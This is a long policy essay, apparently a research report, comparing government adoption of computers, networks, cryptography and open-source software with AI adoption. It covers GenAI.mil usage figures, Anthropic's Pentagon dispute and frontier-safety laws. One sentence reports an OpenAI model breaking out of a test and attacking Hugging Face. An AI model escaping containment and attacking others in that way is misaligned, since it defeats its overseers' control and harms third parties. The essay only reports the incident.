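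Competing official standards might explain a small part of the internet's delay in government. Federal agencies had to specify a rival set of protocols from 1990 to 1995, but that was less than five years of a 27-year scale lead, and many agencies used the internet's protocols anyway. Minitel fits this explanation better, because a working national service gave French users less reason to switch to the internet. Open-source software took 17 years or more to become routine even though it had no official rival.

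None of the six causes explains the lead in all four technologies. Cost and need seem to matter most for who uses a technology first, while buying rules and permission seem to matter most for how fast it spreads through government. Another likely cause is how much a technology's usefulness depends on other people using it. An office could use a spreadsheet on its own, but a network was of little use to it until the people its staff wanted to reach had joined.

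### Longer leads and the survival of norms

There is some evidence that a longer scale lead helps norms survive. Personal computers have the shortest scale lead, and their users' norms did worst. Free sharing became a minority practice, and federal staff lost control of their machines. Packet networks and open-source software have longer scale leads, and the networks' open standards and the right to copy the software survived.

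Cryptography is evidence against it, because its norm of open publication survived with a rule lead of zero. Open-source software is also evidence against it, because the right to copy code has lasted much better than the expectation of sharing improvements. The length of the lead can't explain that difference, since both norms are the same age and had the same lead.

Four cases are too few to settle the question, even if leads and survival matched perfectly. Four technologies can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. Three measures are available for all the technologies, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one such match would be about 12 per cent. The actual match is imperfect, and the ranking of survival is a judgement. There are also more possible causes than cases, and the cases influenced one another. For example, Berkeley's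 version of Unix spread the internet's protocols, and volunteers put strong encryption into open-source software.

The norms that lasted mostly saved large institutions money or trouble. Free standards, free code and publicly tested ciphers are useful to a ministry or a bank. The norms of sharing improvements, leaving users in control and treating all network traffic alike restrict what such institutions can do, and they weakened. User-held encryption keys are a partial exception. They hinder the police, but businesses and officials also need to protect their own messages.

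Enforcement also matters. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from nuclear power, research on artificially cooling the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Korzekwa found that norms could hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules supported them. Scientists seemed to have the most influence early on, but their informal norms could also give way quickly. Climate scientists treated artificial cooling as taboo until Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist, published a paper on it in 2006. Within about two years, the number of papers on it had risen more than twentyfold. Korzekwa calls some of his conclusions very speculative, but copyleft, which courts enforce, fits them well.

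### Wu's cycle from open to closed

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu described a pattern in which an information technology goes "from somebody's hobby to somebody's industry" and from an open system to one controlled by a single company or cartel. Eventually newcomers break it open again. In his account, customers tire of poor quality, established firms feel threatened, and a powerful businessman takes over, often with government help. If this is right, we would expect outsiders' norms to fail once an industry matures, however long the outsiders' lead was.

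In *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo found no clear path from open to closed in the history of personal computers, although the move from the Apple II to the iPhone fits that pattern, as does the concentration of internet services in a few companies. MITS gave the Altair expansion slots because the basic machine could do so little, and competitors hurt the company by using the same design. The Commodore 64, released in 1982, sold more than 17 million units without being an open machine. IBM's computer combined standard parts with an operating system that Microsoft controlled. Companies opened some parts and closed others for commercial reasons, often in the same product.

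The sociologist Paul Starr, who shared Wu's views on current policy, made a broader objection in The American Prospect (2011). He argued that Wu offered no consistent cause for the cycle and changed the meaning of "open" from one industry to another. He also disputed Wu's claim that David Sarnoff, the head of the American company RCA, was to blame for the slow spread of FM radio. FM also struggled in Australia, where Sarnoff had no such influence. It started there in 1947, closed in 1961 for lack of listeners and began again in 1975. Starr thought FM was slow everywhere because AM was already well established, which is ordinary lock-in.

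Starr also complained that Wu left the Defense Department's money and planning out of the history of computing. The packet networks support his point, since their openness depended on public funding. The cycle also fits the other cases poorly. Civilian cryptography began under state control and became more open, and open-source software has kept its central freedom for about forty years. Wu's later version of the cycle is more political. In Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* (2025), he described a recurring public reaction against concentrated economic power, with the New Deal as one example. That gives the cycle a cause but still does not predict when it will turn.

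### Computing and existing power in local government

In *The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (1979), Kraemer and Dutton studied who gained influence when American cities adopted computers. They used 1976 surveys and site visits in 42 cities with more than 50,000 people to compare five predictions: that computers would strengthen professional managers, technical experts, elected politicians, all of these groups together, or whoever already held power.

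The researchers judged that computing had changed somebody's influence in about 80 per cent of the cities. Planners and top managers each gained in 27 per cent, and mayors in 19 per cent. City councils gained in only 5 per cent and lost in 20 per cent. The gains did not appear to be shared among several groups, because officials in the same city did not tend to gain together. Instead, the gains varied with the form of government. Mayors tended to gain where the mayor was strong, and managers where the council employed a professional manager. These results best fitted the prediction that computing would strengthen those who already had power, which Kraemer and Dutton called reinforcement.

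Later work reached similar conclusions. *The Political Character of Computing Developments* (Kling and Kraemer, 1981) found that local computing served efficiency and top administrators more than it widened citizens' choices. *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (Kraemer and King, 2003) argued that small computers had not changed this pattern. Governments used them for word processing and as terminals for central machines. Where middle managers controlled computing, their numbers tended to grow, and where top managers controlled it, they tended to cut middle managers. Santa Monica, California, had a public network that let residents exchange messages with the city government, but even this fitted the pattern, because the city already favoured citizen participation.

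Kraemer and Dutton acknowledged the 1976 study's limits. It covered fairly automated cities at one point in time, relied on the researchers' judgement about influence, and looked only inside city governments. It therefore can't show whether outsiders or the state set the terms for a technology. Reinforcement explains well what happened to personal computers in federal offices, where managers took back control, but it explains less well what happens across a whole society. Telephone monopolies and the NSA were far more powerful than a few dozen engineers and cryptographers, yet they lost much of what they wanted.

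### RAND's comparison of norms and physical assets

In his RAND study, Vermeer compared four technologies, including genetic engineering in the period around 1975. He argued that a technology is easier to govern if people agree on norms for it and if it depends on physical things that a government can monitor. He also stressed cooperation between government and private organisations.

| Characteristic | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
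|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | yes | yes | yes | no |
| High barriers to entry | yes | falling over time | no | no |
| Controllable physical assets | yes | yes | no | yes |

Nuclear technology supports his argument about physical assets. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built or acquired them. Inspectors can look for uranium and for test explosions, but no one can take back a leaked design. The limits on radio interference from personal computers also fit his argument, because each machine was a product that someone could test.

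Encryption fits the pattern less well than the table suggests. It had no physical asset to control, but export licensing still weakened the products companies sold. Licensing could not stop a free program like PGP. The EU's new security law for software also works through manufacturers. So a government may need a person or company it can hold responsible more than it needs a physical object to control.

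Vermeer's point about agreement is stronger. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that altered microbes might cause cancer and voluntarily stopped some experiments. About 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on restrictions that let the research resume. US guidelines soon reflected them. Agreement on editing human embryos was much harder to reach because it involved more people, more money and deeper ethical disputes. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies. Other researchers knew about the work but had not stopped it.

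American cryptographers' voluntary review of papers also worked while the field was small and lapsed as it grew. In both fields, people found it easiest to agree while there were few specialists and little money at stake. None of the four leads measures how long that period lasts. The biologists agreed within a few years of their discovery, while the cryptographers agreed decades after the first export controls.

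## How quickly governments have taken up AI

The Pentagon was using modern AI in its operations about five years after academics showed what the method could do, and it adopted chatbots within about two years. By then large companies had already taken over most of the field, so the people who set AI's norms today have little in common with the members of the Homebrew Computer Club.

### Starting from 2012 or 2022

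The length of AI's civilian lead depends heavily on the choice between two reasonable starting dates. The first is 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto easily won a contest for software that recognises objects in photographs. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers called weights. Their network had several layers of calculation, which is why the method is called deep learning. They trained it on two graphics cards meant for video games. Google began using similar networks for speech recognition on phones the same year.

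The other date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model. This is a much bigger neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The later date suits what most office workers now mean by AI, though 2012 suits the technology as a whole.

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. The first software reached units in the Middle East that December. After thousands of Google employees protested the company's work on the project in 2018, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons, but other companies continued the work. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, and ten months later it supplied the first model for the Pentagon's main chatbot service.

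The Pentagon created its first task force on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2023. The Air Force launched an experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, according to AFRL's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024). The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations that same year, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

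Regulators moved faster than government users. Chinese regulators approved rules on computer-generated text and images five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Four months after the release, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public, but not research or companies' internal use, and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion.

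### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is the best-documented example of a government giving generative AI to its staff. It went live with Google's Gemini on 9 December 2025, 54 days after the order to build it, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared that day on the screens of employees, some of whom had never heard of the service.

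Officials have since given a series of figures that do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | users of generative AI across the department, probably an old figure |
| February 2026 | over 1 million | everyone who had used GenAI.mil |
| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | everyone who had used it, though the official said "every day" |
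| 23 June 2026 | over 1.6 million | everyone who had used it |
| 22 September 2026 | 1.7 million | everyone who had used it |
| 22 September 2026 | about 500,000 | people who use it nearly every day |
| 24 September 2026 | over 2 million | users in one week, with no clear definition |

The June figure came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He said at a recorded Hudson Institute event, *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". Constantin (2026) reported this as 1.5 million daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*.

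The 1.5 million almost certainly counted everyone who had ever used the service. In February the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* had announced one million "unique users" since the launch. Eleven days after Michael spoke, the Pentagon's AI office wrote that more than 1.6 million people "have used" the service (CDAO, 2026). In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, Harper (2026) quotes another official, James Mazol, as saying in September that 1.7 million people had used it and about half a million seemed to do so almost daily. Daily use in June was therefore probably no more than a third of what the headlines reported.

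The starting figure of 80,000 is even less reliable. Michael dated it to December 2025, but Mazol dated the same number to the beginning of President Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. NIPRGPT alone attracted 80,000 users in its first three months and 700,000 before the Pentagon closed it in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Fortune (2026) describes the 80,000 as users of commercial tools, which would leave out NIPRGPT, but Mazol was describing users of models from the military's own laboratories. The number of users roughly doubled by June if the starting figure is NIPRGPT's 700,000, but rose nearly nineteenfold by Michael's figures.

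Nobody has explained the September figure of two million users in one week, from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). It is higher than Mazol's total for the service's whole history, so the two can't both be current counts of the same thing. Mazol's total may have been out of date. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at almost 1.7 million at the start of July, and two popular chatbots had joined the service since then. The two million might also be a count of visits instead of people. The half million regular users are a better guide to how far the Pentagon relies on the service. They make up 12 to 17 per cent of the Pentagon's people, depending on whether there are four million, as CNAS's percentages imply, or three million, as Mazol said.

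The two additions were OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff got both on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had announced the ChatGPT partnership almost seven months earlier, so adding one model took much longer than launching the platform. GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified work. Mazol said the department would also put these models on its secret and top-secret networks.

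Most of the work is routine. Michael's examples in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) include writing job descriptions and drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He was promoting the service and gave no measurements, and Fortune found it unclear whether the work was any good. By June, about 50,000 people had signed up for training, or one for every thirty users.

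These figures are not comparable to the growth in federal personal computers in the early 1980s, though they look far more impressive. An office had to spend several thousand dollars on each personal computer, so every machine in the count reflected a decision that somebody needed it. The Pentagon gave three million people access to GenAI.mil with a single decision. Anyone who tried the service once and disliked it still counts as a user, so the total can never fall. Staff could also start using it immediately because they already had computers and a network, which the government had spent decades installing.

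### The four leads for AI

The two starting dates give very different results.

| Measure | From deep learning in 2012 | From ChatGPT in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | undefined | undefined |
| Use | Project Maven, 2017: +5 years at most | Claude in military operations, 2024: +2 years at most |
| Scale | at least +14 years | at least +4 years |
| Rule | US clearance of a medical program, 2017: about +5 years | Italy's order, March 2023: about four months |

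No government is known to have invented deep learning or large language models independently, although Canadian public grants supported Hinton's research. The estimates of how long civilians used these technologies before governments did are upper limits, because intelligence agencies have vast numbers of images and recordings to sort through and may have tried both technologies earlier than is publicly known.

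The scale leads have not clearly ended. Half a million regular users in one department do not show that most large agencies rely on AI for everyday work. In August 2025 the General Services Administration arranged for civil agencies to buy several companies' chatbots for a dollar or less per agency for about a year, but this shows only that the agencies could use them. The 14-year figure is also doubtful because agencies may have depended on deep learning years ago without noticing, as they once depended on Sendmail. Translation tools, speech recognition and spam filters all came to use it.

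For deep learning, the rule lead ends in early 2017, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a program that used deep learning to analyse heart scans. Counting only rules written for generative AI would extend that lead to 11 years. For ChatGPT, China's August 2023 rules would give a lead of nearly nine months. China's earlier rules on computer-generated content would reduce that lead to zero. American states passed AI safety laws later.

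Measured from comparable products, generative AI isn't clearly spreading through government faster than personal computers did. It seems much faster when its spread since ChatGPT is compared with the main scale leads for the earlier technologies, which range from about 8 to 27 years. But OpenAI released ChatGPT as a finished product backed by a large company, so its nearest equivalent among personal computers is the IBM PC of 1981, not the Altair. Federal agencies were using personal computers routinely within four to six years of the IBM PC's launch. Regulators have been quicker with AI, though, and of the four earlier technologies, only encryption faced binding rules as soon.

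### Testing the case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. They think the last stage usually takes decades. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

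Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption further, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

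They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same caution applies to GenAI.mil. If half a million of the Pentagon's three million people each used it for half an hour of an eight-hour day, their use would take up about 1 per cent of the department's working time.

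Some of the Pentagon's experience in 2026 fits their argument. GenAI.mil began with office work, and Michael said that specialists still drew up target lists "independent of AI". But he said that every combatant command, the headquarters that direct military operations, now had access to AI. He said it could recommend when to strike a target that people had selected, based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. DefenseScoop noted reports that the US military had used AI tools extensively in the war against Iran. Harper reported that more than 100,000 people were using the Maven Smart System, the military software that grew out of Project Maven.

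Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up better for hospitals and courts than for armed forces. Deciding when to strike a target is extremely safety-critical, yet the Pentagon was using Claude in operations within about two years of ChatGPT's release. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay to regulators such as the FDA, which checks medical devices before doctors use them. No outside regulator has to approve American military software, and a war gives commanders an urgent reason to use it. Their argument does hold for letting machines choose targets, if Michael's account is accurate.

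### Who the outsiders are now

Companies took up deep learning long before governments did. Google bought the Toronto team's new company in March 2013, less than a year after the team won the ImageNet contest, whereas hobbyists had more than six years between the Altair and IBM's entry into the personal computer market. Frontier developers now resemble AT&T in 1980 more than a computer club. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its research, but it accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 and became one of the most powerful companies in the field.

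The remaining outsiders are academics, small research organisations and volunteers who adapt published models. Some have real influence. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, a commentary on US policy, two small organisations, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of investigating after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. But outsiders like these usually need a company's permission to study its best models, whereas Merkle could attack a cipher without anyone's permission.

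Much of this dependence comes from the cost of compute, the processing power that AI needs. The Toronto researchers could train a leading model on two graphics cards, but Michael told the Hudson Institute that the Pentagon would not build its own frontier model because it would have to spend "hundreds of billions of dollars". High costs put the state ahead with Colossus and the ARPANET, but companies have been willing to spend more than the state on AI.

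The Pentagon also needs compute to run the models it buys. It has asked for close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to build AI supercomputers and modernise their supporting systems, partly because secret work has to stay on machines isolated from commercial ones. Each chatbot answer uses processing power, so a service for three million people costs more as they use it more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the shortage of capacity scared him and that he wanted staff to use models no larger than each task required.

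Governments can also control the physical chips that AI runs on. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If chips count as part of the technology, civilians had no lead over government rules when ChatGPT was released.

Open-weight models give outsiders back some independence. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a model and change it. Within weeks of the release of Meta's Llama model in early 2023, volunteers had versions running on ordinary laptops. But few outsiders can afford to train a comparable model from scratch, so they depend on companies continuing to publish theirs. Leicht notes that the leading open models are now Chinese, which makes it easier for American officials to present them as a security risk.

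Governments benefit from open weights too, because they can run a model on their own machines without a supplier's agreement. Meta's licence originally banned military use, but by 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama. That November Meta allowed American defence agencies to use its models. Further training can also remove a company's safeguards from a published model. Published weights, like the copies of PGP that had spread abroad by the 1990s, cannot be recalled.

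### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so it could try to limit how the military used the model. It was one of four companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025, and officials planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding to. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any model it bought for any lawful purpose.

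Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits on its operations, and that a supplier should not add others. The underlying disagreement was over who should decide what is safe. Anthropic knew more about how its model might fail, but the military, unlike a private company, answers to elected officials.

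On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, this label lets the government exclude a company whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor.

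Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. The company said the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, in breach of the First Amendment, and that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

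The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation on 8 April. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. At a hearing on 19 May they seemed divided. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Newsday reported. Her two colleagues doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

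Anthropic won in the other court, where a federal judge in California ruled in late August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company and had not given it a fair chance to respond first. The judge did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. They had considered using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies essential to national defence, to compel Anthropic to cooperate. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with the company after condemning it, and the government was discussing work on its newer model, Mythos.

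On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Henderson dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

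The majority's argument could apply to any frontier developer that keeps control of its model, since any such developer can change how the model behaves. The California judge's reasoning is more persuasive on the government's motives, because officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to have kept Claude running for months or sought a new agreement. But the appeals court only had to decide whether Hegseth's decision was within his powers, not whether it was wise.

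Anthropic's limits did not stop the Pentagon from adopting AI, because Google, OpenAI and xAI could also supply it. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid depending on any one AI company. That is sensible for the military, but it also means that one developer's norm has little effect unless its competitors adopt it too.

### Government influence over model releases

The US government has also begun to influence which models companies release and when. The administration tells frontier developers that it wants a say in decisions affecting security, and they generally cooperate, although Leicht says no law gives officials this authority. The administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to a powerful model through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected partners. OpenAI delayed its 5.6 series of models at the government's request.

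Officials went further with Anthropic's Fable 5, using export controls to take the model off the market. Anthropic could withdraw it because, unlike PGP, it ran on servers the company controlled. Officials accepted its release only after long negotiations, in which Anthropic had to demonstrate the model's classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests and make the model refuse them.

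Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, is making this arrangement more formal. Under the order, the NSA is to define which models matter for national security, and the government can examine them before release through a voluntary process, with about four weeks to respond. The arrangement resembles the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the early 1980s, but an AI company has much more to lose than an academic from offending the government, so its participation is less clearly voluntary.

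Leicht thinks tighter control is likely and partly justified, because some models can already attack critical infrastructure and may soon help people create dangerous germs. A company can promise only that its safeguards will probably work for a while, which is unlikely to satisfy an intelligence official. But he worries that officials will use their early access to delay releases for weak reasons, and that decisions will move from civilian agencies to intelligence agencies. These are predictions by a commentator who wants power spread more widely, though the cases he describes give them some support.

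He recommends giving independent evaluators a larger role because they often know more than the government about testing models, but secrecy could prevent this. The administration plans to classify its decisions about which models count as security risks, and it has declined to publish its framework for access to the most capable ones. Academics who think a model is too dangerous to release, or that the government is wrong to hold it back, would then have to argue without knowing the criteria.

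## How AI safety norms become law and become hard to change

While American officials negotiated in private over individual models, state legislators were turning a more public norm into law. Under this norm, developers of the most capable models should publish how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Outside researchers and one company worked out this norm in 2023, and it became binding in California in January 2026.

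### From a company policy to state law

The idea took shape at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states in advance which AI abilities its safeguards could not handle, what protection each would need, how it will test for them, how it will respond, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. METR hoped such policies would appeal to both people who wanted to halt AI development and people who thought it too early to worry, because a developer would stop only if its tests found a danger. A month later, after readers criticised the page, METR reworded it to make clear that such policies were no substitute for regulation. It wanted them to give regulators tested procedures to start from.

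Anthropic published the first such policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. Anthropic (2023) modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They worked like this:

1. Anthropic describes a dangerous ability, such as substantially helping someone to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with this ability would need.
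2. It tests a model each time its effective compute has grown fourfold, and every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra processing power.
3. It sets the tests to trigger early, about a sixfold increase in effective compute before the real danger. A model that narrowly avoids triggering one test can therefore grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the danger level.
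4. If a model triggers a test before the safeguards are ready, Anthropic pauses training.
5. Anthropic publishes the test results after releasing the model, where possible.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The British government also encouraged the practice by asking leading companies for their safety policies in October 2023. The companies published them just before its first AI summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that they also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring its risks below their own limits.

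Four more companies joined later, but only 12 of the 20 had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of the others, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower (METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them). Publishing a policy did not guarantee much testing either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities that could help bioterrorists or hackers.

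California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were already doing, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53. California Legislature (2025) lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors, so outsiders had a part in the law as well as in the original idea. Legislators based their case for SB 53 on the existing norm. They found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, according to the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws.

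| Step | Date | Time since Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 8 months |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models apply | August 2025 | 1.9 years |
| California's SB 53 in force | January 2026 | 2.3 years |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 in force | January 2027 | 3.3 years |
| Illinois audits begin | 2028 | at least 4.3 years |

These delays are measured from the norm, so they are not rule leads. They are short compared with those in the earlier cases. Richard Stallman published his software licence in 1989, and 15 years passed before a court in Munich enforced it.

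### What the laws kept, dropped and added

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework is the biggest addition, because a company that breaks its own policy now risks a fine as well as its reputation.

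Under SB 53, a company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. The law requires it to stop training or withhold a model only if it has promised to do so in its own framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, and would have put duties on the data centres that train them. None of the newer state laws includes either requirement. Legislators disagreed most about whether to require outside audits. California added them to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, and New York also removed them from its bill. Illinois kept them, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

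| Rule | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside evaluation | Protection for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | none | optional | no |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | company must say whether it used any | yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | company must say whether it used any | no |
| Illinois SB 315 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | yearly audit from 2028 | yes |
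| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | required, with exceptions | yes |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The act gives few details, so a code of practice supplies them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are obeying the act. The code covers more risks than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. It requires outside evaluation unless a company's model is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that even this went further than the act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the code's work on reducing technical risks, replied that companies should not "grade their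 own homework".

Legislators also addressed an omission in the voluntary Seoul agreement. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a forum post, criticised the agreement for ignoring models that companies use only internally, perhaps to develop more AI. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from this internal use, normally every three months.

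The promise to pause has nearly disappeared. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its policy without that promise. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that if it stopped while its competitors continued, less careful companies would take the lead. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could do the company serious harm. Williams and Freund were disappointed at first but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company would probably not keep. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting Anthropic added.

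Anthropic made this change eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the law probably did not cause it, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document. A likelier reason is that no law required its competitors to pause too. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had exposed the same weakness in a norm that only one company follows.

### A threshold that outlived its source

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York put the same threshold into their laws. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above it by public estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that used the same threshold, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove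 just as dangerous as the largest ones. CSIS also points out that more efficient designs could give smaller models the abilities of the most advanced ones, and a fixed threshold would then miss them.

California tried to prepare for this by requiring its technology department to recommend whether to change the definitions, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year, but only the legislature can change them. The European AI Office can act faster because it can directly bring a smaller model under the strictest rules if it decides the model poses a serious risk.

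### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that the international principles should be agreed first.

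Some of the American laws already include disclosure and independent checks, so the compact could spread an existing norm. It would not bind any company until governments wrote it into law. Its members would include the United States and China, so it would be harder to conclude than a national law, but more useful if they agreed.

### An urn model of early adoption

Legislators often copy each other. California lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, and New York and Illinois then used 50 too. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that copying an existing rule makes things simpler for companies but entrenches that rule further.

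A simple model called a Pólya urn shows why the order of adoption can matter. An urn starts with one ball for standard A and one for standard B. Each government draws a ball at random, adopts that standard, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind. The more governments have chosen A, the more likely the next one is to choose it.

Suppose the first two adoptions are both A, so the urn holds three A balls and one B. As the adoptions continue, A's share of the balls settles at some level x, which depends on chance. If the urn now holds a balls for A and b for B, the probability density of x is proportional to:

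xᵃ⁻¹(1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

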